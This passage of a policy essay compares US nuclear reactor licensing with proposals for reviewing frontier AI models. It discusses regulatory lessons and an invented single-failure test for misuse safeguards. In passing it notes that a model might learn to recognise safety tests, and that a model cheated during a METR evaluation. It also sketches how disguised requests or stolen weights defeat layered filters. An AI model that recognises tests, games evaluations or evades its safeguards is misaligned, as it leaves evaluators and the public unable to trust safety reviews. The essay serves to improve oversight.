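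Reactors also last for decades, and a company that wanted to change a reactor's safety equipment had to justify the change. An AI company can update a model often, so a review may soon describe a version that nobody uses. The company can also use a model internally before any pre-release review, which is another of Salvador's five obstacles.

Reactor reviewers could ask for a site farther from people when they doubted the equipment. A model that people use over the internet has no remote site. The closest equivalent is to release it first to a small group of trusted users, but that protection ends if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Hatz reports that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

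Finally, the AEC had its own laboratories and test reactors, and an experiment it ran in Idaho cast doubt on emergency cooling. Private companies dominate AI, and Schuett and colleagues note that they employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. An outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for the model and much of the evidence about it.

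### Six possible lessons

Published authors draw some of the lessons below, though not always from reactors. The others are inferences from the AEC's history.

| Possible lesson | Who draws it | Reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| Record the reasons for each decision | Inference | ACRS letters with little reasoning; the unwritten limit on city reactors |
| Publish interim guidance before binding rules | Schuett and colleagues, for AI in general | Drafts of 1965 and 1967, rule of 1971 |
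| Make developers state their own criteria | Belfield, in the form of safety cases | Principal design criteria |
| Name what the criteria do not cover | Inference | Four unresolved matters listed in 1971 |
| Decide early what happens to approved systems | Inference | Backfitting rule of 1970; exemption of older plants in 1992 |
| Keep a second reviewer | Schuett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators; the reactor argument is an inference | ACRS questions about melted cores in 1966 |

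If reviewers record their reasons, others can compare cases and look for a principle behind them. The AEC staff did something similar when they turned their habits into draft criteria. But an explanation of why one model's safeguards were adequate may be out of date by the next model, and the most useful details might help attackers or competitors. To protect those details, reviewers could keep a full record for each other and publish a shorter one. The reasons would still go out of date, but dating the record would let the next reviewer see which assumptions had changed.

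Interim guidance lets people find mistakes before a binding rule makes them harder to correct, but vague guidance can stay in place for years. The AEC took more than five years to turn its first published draft into a binding rule, and it still had not defined "abundant" cooling. An AI draft that old would predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. An expiry date would force regulators to review the guidance. Schuett and colleagues intended their principles to come with close supervision. If American officials adopted the principles but kept federal testing voluntary, developers would interpret the principles for themselves.

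**Developers' own criteria** make sense when designs vary and the developer knows its system best. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the best argument against relying on them. They object that AI companies, rather than democratic institutions, are deciding how much risk the public should accept. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

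Khlaaf and West are right about who should decide, but they give nuclear regulators too much credit. They write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. Yet the AEC licensed reactors without saying how much risk was undue. It could still use the construction permit to hold a company to the company's own criteria. An AI company can revise its safety framework, so a published framework protects the public less than a permit condition would.

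**Naming the gaps** in a review is honest and takes little effort. An AI regulator might admit, for instance, that its tests don't show how a model behaves when thousands of copies work together. But the list could help attackers if it were too specific, and officials could use it as an excuse to leave the work undone. The four matters that the AEC listed as unresolved were still in the criteria in 2002. Assigning each gap to a named person with a deadline would make such delays harder.

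The case for protecting **approved systems** from new requirements is weaker for AI than for reactors, because an AI company can often add a filter to a model on its own servers far more cheaply than a utility could alter a reactor. Deciding which updates should trigger a new review is more urgent. Reviewing every small change would leave reviewers no time for other work, but without any such reviews, a developer could replace most of an approved model without asking. Regulators also need to settle the rules for published weights before the first approval, because nobody can reliably recall downloaded copies.

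A second reviewer may notice what the first missed. The ACRS pressed the question of melted cores when the staff's assumptions were inconsistent. But PG&E lost its Bodega Bay plant after satisfying only one of its two reviewers, and AI has few qualified evaluators. Some writers want more central authority. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for putting commercial nuclear power under a single federal regulator, but that regulator also had to promote the industry. A single agency can still have two reviewers, as the AEC did. Two AI reviewers should ideally be able to test the model separately, since two people reading the same company report may repeat its mistakes.

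### When to write the rules

The AEC might have done harm by setting a numerical limit too soon. If it had set one for fuel temperature in 1967, it could easily have chosen the Ergen task force's figure of about 3,600°F instead of the 2,200°F it chose in 1973. Companies would have designed plants around the higher figure, and the backfitting rule would have made the mistake harder to correct.

AI regulators could make the same kind of mistake by writing a testing method into law before they understand the problem. Under a rule banning models with a time horizon above 100 hours, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been allowed if METR counted cheating as failure but banned if METR counted it as success.

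Developers may also focus on passing the test instead of achieving its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had to write that software, but an AI model might learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns about formal compliance more generally, citing research that found Japanese regulators had overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima accident.

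Written rules also don't guarantee fast or consistent decisions. The NRC's rules are being rewritten 55 years after the General Design Criteria took effect, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) lists speed, efficiency and consistency as aims of the rewrite.

But if regulators wait to write a standard, the developer and the reviewer still have to settle between them whether each model is safe enough. Reactor companies did this in private meetings with the AEC staff, who could refuse to support a permit. An American AI evaluator usually has no such power, and METR even needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Waiting therefore leaves AI developers in a stronger bargaining position than reactor companies had.

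Lorica (2026) is wary of regulation and prefers to rely on existing laws for particular industries, but he also sees the problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, he finds it practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors. He asks, however, who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

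*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores specific rules higher and puts "vague safety standards with little technical detail, deferred to future development" near the bottom of its scale. This would discourage governments from putting off hard decisions, but it could also reward specific rules that are wrong. The AEC's draft margins of 60°F and 120°F for brittle steel would probably score higher for specificity than the final "sufficient margin", whether or not the figures were right.

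Regulators can write some kinds of rules before others. The AEC's inspectors could check a company's quality assurance records before anyone had agreed how much emergency cooling was enough. An AI regulator could already require evaluators to record which version of a model they tested, what tools and how many attempts they allowed it, and how they scored cheating. Schuett and colleagues agree that rules on what developers must report can already be specific. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that regulators can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Requiring evaluators to keep records seems a good first step.

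Limits on capability could stay in dated guidance for longer, but regulators would still need to start work on the binding rules early. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the NRC's two-step licence as one model for AI approval. They think Congress would have to act first and that ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI.

### A single-failure test for misuse safeguards

Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at the company wants "layers of redundancy" around model releases. The AEC used its single-failure test to require redundancy in reactors. An invented version for AI might read:

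> If any single safeguard fails, the remaining safeguards must still prevent the model from giving a user substantial help with a serious attack. One event that defeats several safeguards counts as a single failure.

Suppose a developer has four safeguards. One filter screens users' requests, training teaches the model to refuse harmful ones, another filter checks its answers, and staff monitor accounts for suspicious activity. A reviewer could go through the possible failures:

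1. **The request filter stops working.** The model still refuses harmful requests and the second filter checks its answers, so the design may pass.
2. **A user disguises a harmful request.** The first filter misses it and the model answers. The second filter, which the developer built from the same model, misses it too. Only the monitoring staff are left, and they may notice too late.
3. **The developer updates the model.** Both filters suited the old version and now miss some harmful exchanges. The reviewer has to decide whether an update counts as a single event.
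4. **Someone steals the weights.** The thief can run the model without the filters or the monitoring, and may be able to retrain it to stop refusing. The design fails.

The second case resembles two pumps with the same weak bearing. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the effect of shared weaknesses with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing safer AI and tentatively concluded that many shared the same weaknesses. They did not study filters or account monitoring, so reviewers would have to check those separately.

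Attackers make matters worse because they can keep trying. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts then has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) uses reactor history to argue that developers should build good values into a model throughout training instead of adding external safety measures afterwards. The fourth case gives this argument some support, because someone who steals the weights can discard a filter more easily than values the model has learned. But the thief might also remove those values by retraining the model, so the developer would still have to protect the weights.

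The invented rule sounds clear, but several of its words have no agreed measurement:

| Words in the rule | What a reactor reviewer could check | What an AI reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "single safeguard" | A pump or valve on a drawing | A way to separate safeguards that depend on the same model or training data |
| "fails" | Whether a pump starts and how much water it delivers | An agreed number of attempts, and an agreed level of skill for the attacker |
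| "prevent" | From 1971, whether the calculated fuel temperature stays below a limit | A maximum success rate, for each attempt or for each attacker |
| "substantial help" | No close equivalent | A comparison with what the same person could do using other tools |
| "one event" | A fire or a loss of power, though some cases remained unsettled | A rule for related attacks, updates and stolen weights |

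Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements for misuse safeguards fairly abstract because the best techniques are likely to change. They suggest that standards bodies instead set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. Developers would then be free to improve their methods, but someone would still have to decide how many jailbreaks to attempt in testing, who should attempt them and how many could succeed.

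The AEC adopted its single-failure test before it had decided when a broken pipe should count as a failure, and reviewers could still use the test to find weak points in a design. AI reviewers could now use a similar test to find safeguards that would fail together. That test would be much harder to defend as the standard for deciding whether to release a model.
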